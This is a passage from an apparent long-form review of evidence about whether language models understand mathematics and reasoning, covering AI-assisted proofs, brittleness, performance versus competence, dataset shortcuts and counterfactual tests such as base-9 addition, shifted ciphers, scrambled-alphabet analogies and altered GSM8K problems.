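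A little evidence about explanation bears on the question. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra to state what one central part of the Unique Games proof achieves, and it did so by combining claims scattered through the paper. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, which Rubinstein wrote with three AI systems. It is unfinished and still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. Finding the compact core of a long argument is close to what Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding. But people worked on both the shorter proof and the guide, so people and models again share the credit.

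The proofs refute the claim that language models trained on human text can only rearrange what people already know. Anyone who still calls these models stochastic parrots, as Aaronson's title ironically does, has to accept that they can settle questions mathematicians had failed to answer for more than a century. If understanding is a matter of ability, the proofs are strong evidence that the models understand some mathematics.

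The map-and-territory objection is mainly about the empirical world, and Sutton exempted mathematics from his version before any of these proofs existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to carry over to anything people can definitely test. Williams thinks they may not reach far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Much of the difference between mathematics and the empirical world is in the time and effort it takes to find out that an idea is wrong. Lean can reject a faulty proof in hours or less, and a system can try again as often as its developers' budget allows. But someone has to go to the boiler to learn whether X is a valve or a needle, and researchers have to wait twenty years to learn what a drug does to patients over that time.

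## What a failure on an unfamiliar problem shows

Critics of language models have long collected easy questions that the models get wrong. In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told GPT-2 that he had put two trophies on a table and then added another, and the model gave the total as five. Failures like this are more puzzling when a model can answer nearly identical questions. Researchers call a model *brittle* if its performance drops sharply when a problem is changed in a way that should not make it harder. Many critics think brittleness shows that the model never understood the original problem either.

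### Ways for a problem to be new

Suppose a model can answer the question "If a train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 35 minutes, when does it arrive?" Someone could make the problem less familiar in at least five ways.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | A ferry sails at twenty to ten and the crossing lasts 35 minutes |
| Numbers | The train leaves at 9:47 and takes 88 minutes |
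| Combination | The train also crosses into a time zone one hour ahead, and the passenger has to catch a bus |
| Rules | Every hour has 50 minutes |
| Domain | Someone has to work out how a newly invented game is scored by watching people play it |

Failing the ferry version of the problem is a clear case of brittleness, because the arithmetic is the same. With 50-minute hours, the train arrives at 10:25, but many people would say 10:15 out of habit. Some drop in performance is normal on that version, so researchers need to know how much worse people do on it before they can call the model brittle.

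New numbers are nearly as clear a case as new wording. In *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*, a May 2022 post, Marcus cites research by Yasaman Razeghi and Sameer Singh, who found that models like GPT-3 added more accurately when a sum resembled their training examples. He concludes that the models had learned addition piecemeal and had no abstract notion of it. His reading of those results is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to all neural networks, since a small one learned a general procedure for adding on a clock with 113 hours.

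### Interpolation and extrapolation

Sceptics often put the point in statistical terms. *Interpolation* means making predictions for inputs similar to the training examples, and *extrapolation* means making predictions for inputs with few or no similar training examples. Suppose the LOOK-UP program for falling objects had an entry for each whole second from 1 to 10 and drew straight lines between neighbouring entries. For 2.5 seconds it would give 31.9 metres, close to EQUATION's 30.6. For 20 seconds it would have to extend its last line and would give 1,421 metres instead of 1,960. The more sophisticated sceptics whom Millière and Buckner describe say that language models likewise do well near their training examples and become unreliable further away.

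The distance between two pieces of text is much harder to measure than the distance between two times. There are about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> pairs of twelve-digit numbers, far more than the number of tokens in any training set, so a random sum of two such numbers is almost certainly new. But each column only requires adding two digits and perhaps a carry, which appears in the training data many times. Whether the sum requires extrapolation therefore depends on whether we compare whole sums or single columns.

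Developers train models on much of the web and often keep the training data secret. An outsider can search the web for a test question but can't rule out that the model was trained on a close paraphrase, which is known as contamination.

Researchers who control the training data can avoid this difficulty. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which each verb was next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects when the two were many words apart. So some networks can extrapolate in at least one respect that researchers chose beforehand, but this doesn't show how far a large commercial model can.

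### From brittleness to missing understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer call unpredictable errors and poor generalization "key indicators" that AI systems lack understanding. The inference is that anyone who understood a problem's structure would also solve an altered version with the same structure. On this reasoning, a model that solves only the familiar version doesn't understand the structure and must have solved that version some other way. Those who accept the map-and-territory objection add that the model lacks understanding because it learned from descriptions.

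A single wrong answer is weak evidence, because software usually picks tokens partly at random. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has an 88% chance of getting it wrong at least once in twenty attempts. Marcus acknowledges that he and his collaborator Ernest Davis could try only about 150 examples on GPT-3, because they had to borrow someone else's access, and that this gave them "a pretty good hunch" at best.

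The change may also have made the problem harder for the model in a way people don't notice. For instance, some models fail at letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, and researchers disagree about whether these models can't draw analogies or just can't count positions in the new alphabet.

Even when a language model fails because it lacks understanding, learning from text may not be the cause, because networks trained on photographs are brittle too. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes image classifiers that label an overturned school bus on a wintry road as a snowplow. Many also label a picture of a cat as an elephant if the cat has been given an elephant's skin texture. When researchers trained such networks on pictures in which texture did not help identify the object, the networks began to use shape. The original networks had apparently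 relied on texture because it was enough to do well in training. A model trained on text could fail for the same reason, in which case the cause would be what the training rewarded and not the fact that people wrote the examples.

### Performance and competence

The claim that anyone who understood would have succeeded is the most doubtful step. Psychologists and linguists distinguish *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. Firestone points out that babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet in experiments they stare longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. They seem to expect objects to fall, and may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

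The distinction doesn't excuse every failure. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never speak English, but that might be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar of sign language, which makes it more likely that he lacked the capacity.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers readily suspect that a good score overstates a language model's competence, but rarely that a bad score understates it. Millière and Rathkopf call this omission *auxiliary oversight*, because it overlooks obstacles unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure.

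One such obstacle is the form of the question. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models know that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. They asked some models which sentence was better and also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed more grammatical knowledge than the answers did. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions a base model that could not answer a test about false beliefs in the required format but might still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different endings.

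People also often get help on tests that models don't. In one study, people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind pointed out that the people had been given instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the test sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples may have taught the models the skill, but the training may have taught it to the people too, so the original comparison was unfair either way.

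Other obstacles are inside the model. Some models do much better when they can write out intermediate steps or do more computation before answering. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that reprocesses its internal state several times. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars, by naming what was too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". A network can also contain a general procedure for a task and still give wrong answers because memorized answers interfere.

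A defender could explain away any failure by suggesting some hidden obstacle. The cases of the babies and Nim suggest a reasonable rule, which is to name the obstacle, remove it and test again. Firestone reports a failure that he thinks remains once such obstacles are removed. Researchers trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes in a picture were the same or different, which is trivial for people, and all nine did little or no better than chance. The networks had the same two possible answers as people, and poor eyesight couldn't explain the difference. This is good evidence that those networks, which were not language models, had not learned the same-different relation.

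Millière and Rathkopf also warn against *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. On their view, a network can add if it uses a general method, even an unfamiliar one, but not if it looks up memorized sums. This fits the usual reason for caring about brittleness, which is that a general method keeps working when the numbers change.

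### Success through shortcuts

A high score can be as misleading as a low one. In 2019 the language model BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Each item gave a claim, a reason and two statements, and BERT had to pick the statement that made the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim was that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason was that people can choose not to use it. The right statement was that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one was that they all do.

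BERT's best run scored 77%, only three points below the average for people without training in the task. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found this suspicious because the test seemed to require knowledge about the world that BERT had not been given. They found that the word "not" appeared in exactly one of the two statements in 64% of items, and that the statement with "not" was right in 61% of those. Someone who picked the statement with "not" in those items and guessed on the rest would score about 57% without reading the argument. Other common words were also clues. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the statements alone, with no claim or reason, its best run still reached 71%.

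They then added a copy of each item with the claim reversed. In the Google example, the claim became that Google is a harmful monopoly, which made the other statement the right answer. Each statement was now right once and wrong once, so clues in the statements no longer helped to identify the right answer. BERT's average accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, and its best run reached 53%.

This test is much better designed than the one with the trophies. Someone who follows the original argument should find the reversed one about equally easy, and Niven and Kao identified the *shortcut*, a pattern that happens to go with the right answers, before they removed it. They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That is fair for this model and this test, but BERT had only 1,210 training items for this task, so the result is weak evidence about what a language model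 could learn from more.

Mitchell and Krakauer expect that larger models could exploit correlations too subtle for people to notice, in which case no ordinary test could rule out their use. They also ask whether such correlations should still be called shortcuts if they worked as well as human understanding. On an ability-based account, they should not, provided that they kept working on new problems. On a model-based account, researchers would have to look inside the network to decide.

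### Errors that people make

People's reasoning is brittle too. Many people call this argument valid: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. Far fewer accept that all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. The two arguments have the same form, and neither is valid, since the readers who write essays might not include any students. Psychologists call this difference a *content effect*. In one classic study, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

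A puzzle that Peter Wason devised more than fifty years ago has a similar effect. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could. Most people choose D, but many more choose 3 than 7. They do much better when the cards stand for drinkers and show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Education helps, but in one study even academic mathematicians solved the version with letters and numbers less than half the time.

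Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and several language models newly written problems of these kinds, so that the models could not have memorized the answers (*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, 2024). On very simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models both did well whatever the content. On the arguments about students and similar topics, both strongly tended to answer "valid" when the conclusion was believable.

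On the card puzzle, where a random choice of two cards is right one time in six, people did not do significantly better than chance overall. An earlier version of the paper, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), reports that the slowest 15% of participants beat chance, but only when the rule was realistic. The large models did better than people, and they also did better when the rule was realistic. When people got it wrong, they tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions, while models more often picked a card to which the rule doesn't apply, such as the F.

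Someone can understand a rule in familiar situations and fail to apply it in unfamiliar ones, so failing an altered problem is not enough to show a lack of understanding. If it were, most people would not understand the word "if". In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner discusses the bias of scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence, which he calls "anthropofabulation".

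Similar errors don't establish similar understanding, however. Lampinen and colleagues consider two explanations for the models' content effects. The models might have copied people's bad inferences from the training text, which would fit Sutton's view that models imitate people. Or believable conclusions might usually be true, so that relying on believability helps a model predict text, just as it helps people in everyday life.

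In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objects to excusing machines' mistakes by pointing to human ones. People are bad at arithmetic, he says, but building a machine that makes arithmetic errors wouldn't show that it was generally intelligent. He is right about whether a machine is reliable or generally intelligent. But the comparison with people is relevant to whether a machine understands, because people are the clearest examples of something that does.

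### How much one failure should count

Bayes' theorem shows how much a failure should change someone's opinion. Let *U* mean that a model understands a certain kind of problem and *F* that it fails on a new example:

$$P(U \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(F \mid U)\,P(U) + P(F \mid \text{not } U)\,P(\text{not } U)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts undecided, with *P*(*U*) = 0.5. She thinks a model would fail 90% of the time without understanding and 30% of the time with it. After a failure, her probability that the model understands falls to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.45), or 0.25.

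Now suppose she learns that the prompt was confusing, and that even a model with understanding would have failed 70% of the time. The probability that the model understands then falls only to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.45), or about 0.44, so the same wrong answer is now very weak evidence against understanding.

Shortcuts also make a success weaker evidence of understanding. With the original numbers, a correct answer would raise the probability of understanding from 0.5 to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.05), or about 0.88. If a shortcut let models without understanding succeed 60% of the time, the probability would rise only to about 0.54. BERT's 77% stopped being impressive when Niven and Kao found that it was easy to score well without following the arguments.

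Several failures are much stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. Three independent failures on clear prompts would lower the probability from 0.5 to about 0.04, but if the same confusing format caused all three, she would learn little more from them than from the first.

### Marcus and Alexander

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander retested Marcus's examples. In *My Bet*, he gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, along with similar prompts in case OpenAI had trained it on Marcus's. By his count it got between five and seven of the nine right, including the one about trophies. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and gave the newer version four and a half points. One of the six was a story about someone who added a little grape juice to cranberry juice. The original GPT-3 had continued it with "You are now dead", while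 the newer version had the drinker take a sip to see whether the grape juice had ruined the taste.

Alexander saw a pattern in which Marcus says a task requires real intelligence, a bigger model does it a year or two later, and critics find a slightly harder task. He conceded that this doesn't prove Marcus wrong. Someone could fix a silly mistake in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and it would still have nothing like human intelligence.

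In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that the newer model answered particular examples correctly but still had the general problem of lacking a model of the world. Davis asked the newer GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and it answered nine months, on the grounds that a new cow must be born. Marcus also suggested that OpenAI might have added examples like his to the training data, although Alexander's similar prompts are some evidence against this.

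Davis's better objection was that Alexander had retested only the failures. Suppose a model answers 100 questions by tossing a coin and gets 50 wrong. If it tosses the coin again for those 50, it will get about 25 right and seem to have improved, though nothing has changed. When Davis tried the full set of questions on the newer model, he found a more modest improvement and some new mistakes. Marcus and Davis's lists of failures have a selection problem too. The two "like to break things", as Marcus puts it, so the lists don't show how often the models failed.

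Much of the disagreement was about what the failures were evidence of. GPT-2's answer about the trophies is good evidence that GPT-2 was bad at counting trophies, whatever its successors answered. But Marcus also used the failures as evidence against the general approach of training large networks on text, and the successors' answers matter a great deal to that argument. If models of the same kind keep overcoming the failures on his lists, a limit of the approach didn't cause those failures. Marcus called them "evidence (not proof)" and put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, compared with the 60% he attributed to Alexander.

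A critic who replaces each solved example with a new one should say in advance what would change his mind. Marcus did so when he promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a future "GPT-10", differing from GPT-3 only in size, could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. The condition about size makes this hard to settle, because today's models differ from GPT-3 in their post-training and tools as well as their size. Their successes show that the old failures were fixable, but not that size alone fixed them.

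In 2022, image generators could not reliably draw new combinations of objects, such as a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it. Alexander bet one of his readers $100 that by June 2025 a system would get every element right in at least three of five complicated prompts. He claimed victory too early, in September 2022, but ChatGPT 4o met the terms in 2025 (Alexander, 2025, *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*). In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the bet's specific terms, but denied that AI had mastered combining parts into wholes in general. Both can be right, since five prompts are a small sample of the possible combinations.

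Marcus has responded to the mathematical results of 2026 in a similar way. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses how much Alpöge guided the work. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) says that the system behind OpenAI's October results could be a step towards general intelligence, or could just be a clever use of Lean that works nowhere else. He complains that OpenAI didn't disclose its method or how often the system failed. This is fair, because nobody can work out a success rate from 722 manuscripts without knowing how many attempts failed.

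## Tests that alter familiar problems

Lists of failures like Marcus's don't show how often a model fails. Researchers can measure this by choosing a task that models do well, changing one thing about it, and comparing scores on many original and altered questions. If the change doesn't make the task harder, a model with a general method should do about equally well on both. Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but a few researchers have run similar tests on newer ones.

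### Addition in base 9

In base 9, the column to the left of the units counts nines instead of tens, so there is no digit 9, and 27 + 62 equals 100. The units, 7 and 2, add up to nine, so the adder writes 0 and carries 1. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also adds up to nine, which gives another 0 and another carried 1. Someone who forgets the change of base will answer 89.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. To check that the models had grasped the instruction, they also asked which number comes next after a given one (in base 9, 10 comes after 8). GPT-4 was the best of the four, with these percentages correct:

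| GPT-4's task | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the next number | 98 | 90 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| Two-digit sums | 82 | 23 | 100 | 38 | 63 |
| Two-digit sums, with a request to think step by step | 60 | 39 | 98 | 57 | 74 |
| The same, after 16 worked examples | 100 | 88 | 100 | 87 | 89 |
| Four-digit sums, step by step, no examples | 24 | 15 | 83 | 9 | 9 |

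GPT-4 usually identified which base to use but still got most base-9 sums wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. This suggests that its success depended partly on how much of its training text involved each base.

Wu and colleagues altered ten other tasks in the same way. When they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess and asked whether an opening was legal, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 88% to 54%, barely better than guessing. They also invented a programming language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 74% of programs in Python and 25% in the invented language. When they rewrote the premises of logic problems to contradict common sense, accuracy fell less, from 99% to 83%.

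"Reasoning or Reciting?" concludes that the models had some general skill but often relied on procedures that worked only in the usual conditions. It argues that a model can use both, because models that did better on the ordinary version of a task usually did better on the altered version too.

Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy on base-9 sums from 39% to 88%, which makes its original score look less damning. The examples couldn't contain the answers to 1,000 other sums, so GPT-4 could evidently use a fairly general method after seeing it demonstrated. Much of the original failure was therefore one of performance rather than competence. Wu and colleagues emphasize the gap that remained. They also suggest that people can adapt to new conditions given enough time, though they didn't test any people. This is probably true of anyone who understands carrying, but many adults would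 want a few worked examples too.

Wu and colleagues raise the possibility that the drops come from training only on text, and that models with some connection to the real world would be more robust. That would support the map-and-territory objection, but base 9 is a poor test of it because nobody learns to add in base 9 by looking at the world. Their test of directions is more relevant. A model had to give the positions of three objects from a description, sometimes on a map with unusual directions. GPT-4 placed all three correctly 98% of the time on an ordinary map, 71% when north and south were swapped, and 9% when the map was upside down. But PaLM-2 did better with north and south swapped, at 95% compared with 84% on the ordinary map. Wu and colleagues think this may be because some software for drawing graphs measures downwards from the top. So here too, the text the model had read may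 explain the result better than its lack of experience.

No one seems to have published a rerun of these eleven tasks on the models of 2026. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar test on small models trained with reinforcement learning. When questions included rules that contradicted known facts, accuracy fell from 75% to 41% for a model with 7 billion weights and from 64% to 36% for one with 3 billion. The paper concludes that the models were reciting what they had memorized, and cites as evidence the reasoning they wrote before answering. That reasoning is weak evidence, though. Millière and Buckner point to research in which the logic of a model's written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer was right.

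### Ciphers and likely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used how language models are trained to predict where they would fail. They took the idea from biology, where an animal's abilities can reflect the problems it has to solve. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds and finds them months later, remembers places better than a related jay that depends less on hidden seeds. Language models are trained to predict text from the internet, so the researchers expected them to do better at common tasks than at rare ones. They also expected models to do better when the right answer is likely text, even when a task has only one correct answer.

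A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People online often use a shift of 13 to hide puzzle answers, but a shift of 12 is more than 100 times rarer. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence in a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

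Bayes' theorem explains why a likely answer might win even when it is wrong:

$$P(\text{message} \mid \text{code}) \propto P(\text{code} \mid \text{message}) \times P(\text{message})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a message fits the coded text, and the second measures how common the message is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has partly worked out the code, and the correct but odd sentence fits 100 times as well as some ordinary sentence. If the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times as common, it is still ten times as probable. A model that decoded perfectly would give the ordinary sentence no chance of producing that code, so it would not matter how common the sentence was.

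McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on likely sentences from the news and on unlikely, jumbled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When the sentences were encoded by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely ones and 13% of the unlikely ones. When it had to put a reversed list of words back in order, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. GPT-4 also had trouble with rare tasks. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

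This is a better use of the training objective than the redescription fallacy, because McCoy and colleagues derived predictions from it and tested them. They claim only that some problems are harder for language models than others, not that models can't solve them, which is why they used simple prompts. A person might also decode ordinary sentences more accurately, since a slip is easier to notice in a sentence that makes sense, but she wouldn't turn a remark about planning into one about the apocalypse, as GPT-4 did. Someone who knows how to shift letters and makes a mistake usually gets a letter or two wrong, so GPT-4's fluent but wrong sentence is fairly good evidence that it was guessing much of it.

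*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports the same kind of test on o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem before answering. The model's accuracy at decoding ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Both figures are much higher than GPT-4's, but o1 was still sensitive to probability. Its gap of 45 points is no smaller than GPT-4's 38, although the two papers may have grouped the sentences differently. o1 also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

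Researchers don't seem to have repeated these comparisons on 2026 models. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses shift ciphers to find out which shifts models favour by default, by giving them messages that contain no real evidence about the shift. A current model that can run programs could avoid the difficulty, since a very short program decodes any shift equally well. But that wouldn't show how well the network itself can shift letters.

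### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people say *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at puzzles like this and several other kinds of analogy. They took this as evidence that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text.

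Hodel and West suspected that GPT-3 might be reciting its training data. In *Response* (2023), they gave it and a group of people the same kind of puzzle with an invented alphabet that begins *x y l k w b f z t*. If *x y l k* changes to *x y l w*, then *w b f z* should change to *w b f t*. They argued that if GPT-3 could reason by analogy, the order of the letters should make little difference. GPT-3 did worse with the new alphabet, at least when the puzzles also used letters more than one step apart. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on scrambled alphabets and found that the models' accuracy fell sharply while people's stayed high.

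Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the new puzzles also require counting. To move along an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to work out each letter's position in the list, and language models were bad at counting items in lists. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run short programs, which it used to find the letters' positions, it did roughly as well as people. Without the programs it did much worse, as in the earlier studies.

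Lewis and Mitchell replied in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that the inventors of letter puzzles wanted to study general mechanisms of analogy, not skills such as numbering the letters and subtracting one position from another. They are right that a person needn't number anything, because she can find *z* in the printed list and look at the letter after it, but that concerns how people solve the puzzle. Webb and colleagues identified locating letters as an obstacle and tested GPT-4 again with programs that did only that, so GPT-4 still had to work out which change to make. Their result is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the analogy but had trouble locating letters in the alphabet.

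This test has the most useful rerun, *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026), which tested five newer models on 1,200 puzzles each in a scrambled alphabet. Half the puzzles used neighbouring letters and half used letters two steps apart. They covered six kinds of change, including moving the last letter forward, sorting the letters, and repairing a sequence with one wrong letter.

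| Model | Letters one step apart | Letters two steps apart | Worst kind of puzzle, two steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99% | 97% | Extending a sequence, 93% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% | Repairing a sequence, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% | Sorting, 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% | Repairing a sequence, 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% | Repairing a sequence, 7% |

People in Webb and colleagues' study scored 51.5% on the puzzles with letters two steps apart. Four of the five models beat that score, GPT-5.4 by a very wide margin. Long and colleagues don't mention giving the models a way to run programs. GPT-5.4's score on neighbouring letters fell from 99% to 89% when they set it to use less effort. The failure that Hodel and West found in GPT-3 has practically disappeared in GPT-5.4.

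The other scores are harder to interpret. Qwen3.8-27B got 63% overall but could repair only 3% of broken sequences, so its overall score is a poor measure of any single ability. It may have misread the kind of change shown in the example, or it may have spotted the incorrect letter but failed to work out the correct one. Long and colleagues say that accuracy alone can't settle the cause. They also didn't test the ordinary alphabet, so their results don't show how much of GLM-5.3's difficulty comes from the scrambling.

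They used a single scrambled alphabet, too. Webb and colleagues had taken theirs from Hodel and West, so it seems to have been on the internet since 2023, and a 2026 model's training data may include several papers that print it. That might make the order of the letters more familiar, though it wouldn't supply the answers to 1,200 puzzles. But GLM-5.3's training data could have included the same papers, and the model still did badly.

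### Changed numbers and small kiwis

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. It is so well known that models may have trained on its test questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 of the questions and wrote 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They compared 25 models' scores on the old and new versions.

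Most of the models did somewhat worse on the new versions, though for some, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between sets of new questions, each containing one version of all 100 questions. The gap between a model's best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple suggested that language models try to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reason logically. They added that a schoolchild who really understood the mathematics wouldn't vary so much just because the names had changed.

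Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *towards more rigorous evaluations*, used the paper as a case study in drawing conclusions without enough statistics. A rough calculation supports them. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such sets will typically be about 18 points apart, even if changing the names and numbers makes no difference at all. Gaps of 12 and 15 points therefore need no special explanation. They do show that a model can solve one version of a problem and miss another, but so can a careless child.

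Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main comparison on 20 of the models. They allowed for the fact that some questions are harder than others in every version, using a model of this form:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,V + c\,\gamma + u_q$$

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *V* is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and $u_q$ is the difficulty of the underlying question. *γ* is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question, a measure of how large they are. If *b* is clearly negative, new versions are harder for the model than originals.

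Without *γ*, they found a statistically significant drop in only 8 of the 20 models. They also noticed that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range didn't increase significantly. Once they included *γ*, four of the eight drops were no longer significant. The difference in number size also weakens the original paper's argument that contamination could explain why 21 of the 25 models scored unusually well on the original questions. All 25 models answered the same 100 originals, so if those questions happened to have easier numbers, every model would benefit.

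Długosz and colleagues then tried different prompts on the eight models with significant drops and concluded that the models failed for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a program to do the sums, so it probably had trouble with arithmetic. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the prompt made it list the known quantities and the goal under separate headings, which suggests it had been losing track of what each number referred to. For two others, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

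A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original questions to compare, so the other 12 models may also have been affected. The study shows that the evidence was too weak for a general verdict on whether language models can reason. The comparison covered 20 fairly small open models from 2024 or earlier and left out OpenAI's models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added conditions to some questions. For example, a 60-minute phone call costs $31 if the price is 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that. It costs $24 if the price also falls to 30 cents after 25 minutes, and $18 if there is then a 25% discount on bills over $10. The models got worse with each added condition, but this drop isn't brittleness, because the conditions make the problem harder and most people would get worse too.

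The researchers' most striking test added an irrelevant detail to math problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and said 185. With such details added, accuracy fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, and considerably even for o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time. Showing the models eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question, without the irrelevant detail, didn't generally fix the errors.

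Neither chance nor larger numbers could easily explain a fall of that size. A more serious alternative is that the models were guessing what the questioner wanted. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a reader might suppose that small kiwis don't count. But the question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and the small ones are still kiwis. Someone who pictured the fruit would be unlikely to subtract five. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave no figures for people, so we don't know how many schoolchildren would make the same mistake.

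Długosz and colleagues did not include the test with irrelevant details in their study, and no one seems to have formally rerun that test on the leading models of 2026. The kiwi problem would now be a bad choice for a rerun, because it became famous and any recent model has probably been trained on text about it.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A person who can define a concept can usually recognize an example of it, so examiners often ask for definitions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this doesn't hold for language models. A model may correctly explain that the first line of an ABAB verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, and then complete a verse with a word that doesn't rhyme. The researchers call this failure "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly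 built to impress Catherine the Great, and describe it as pervasive.

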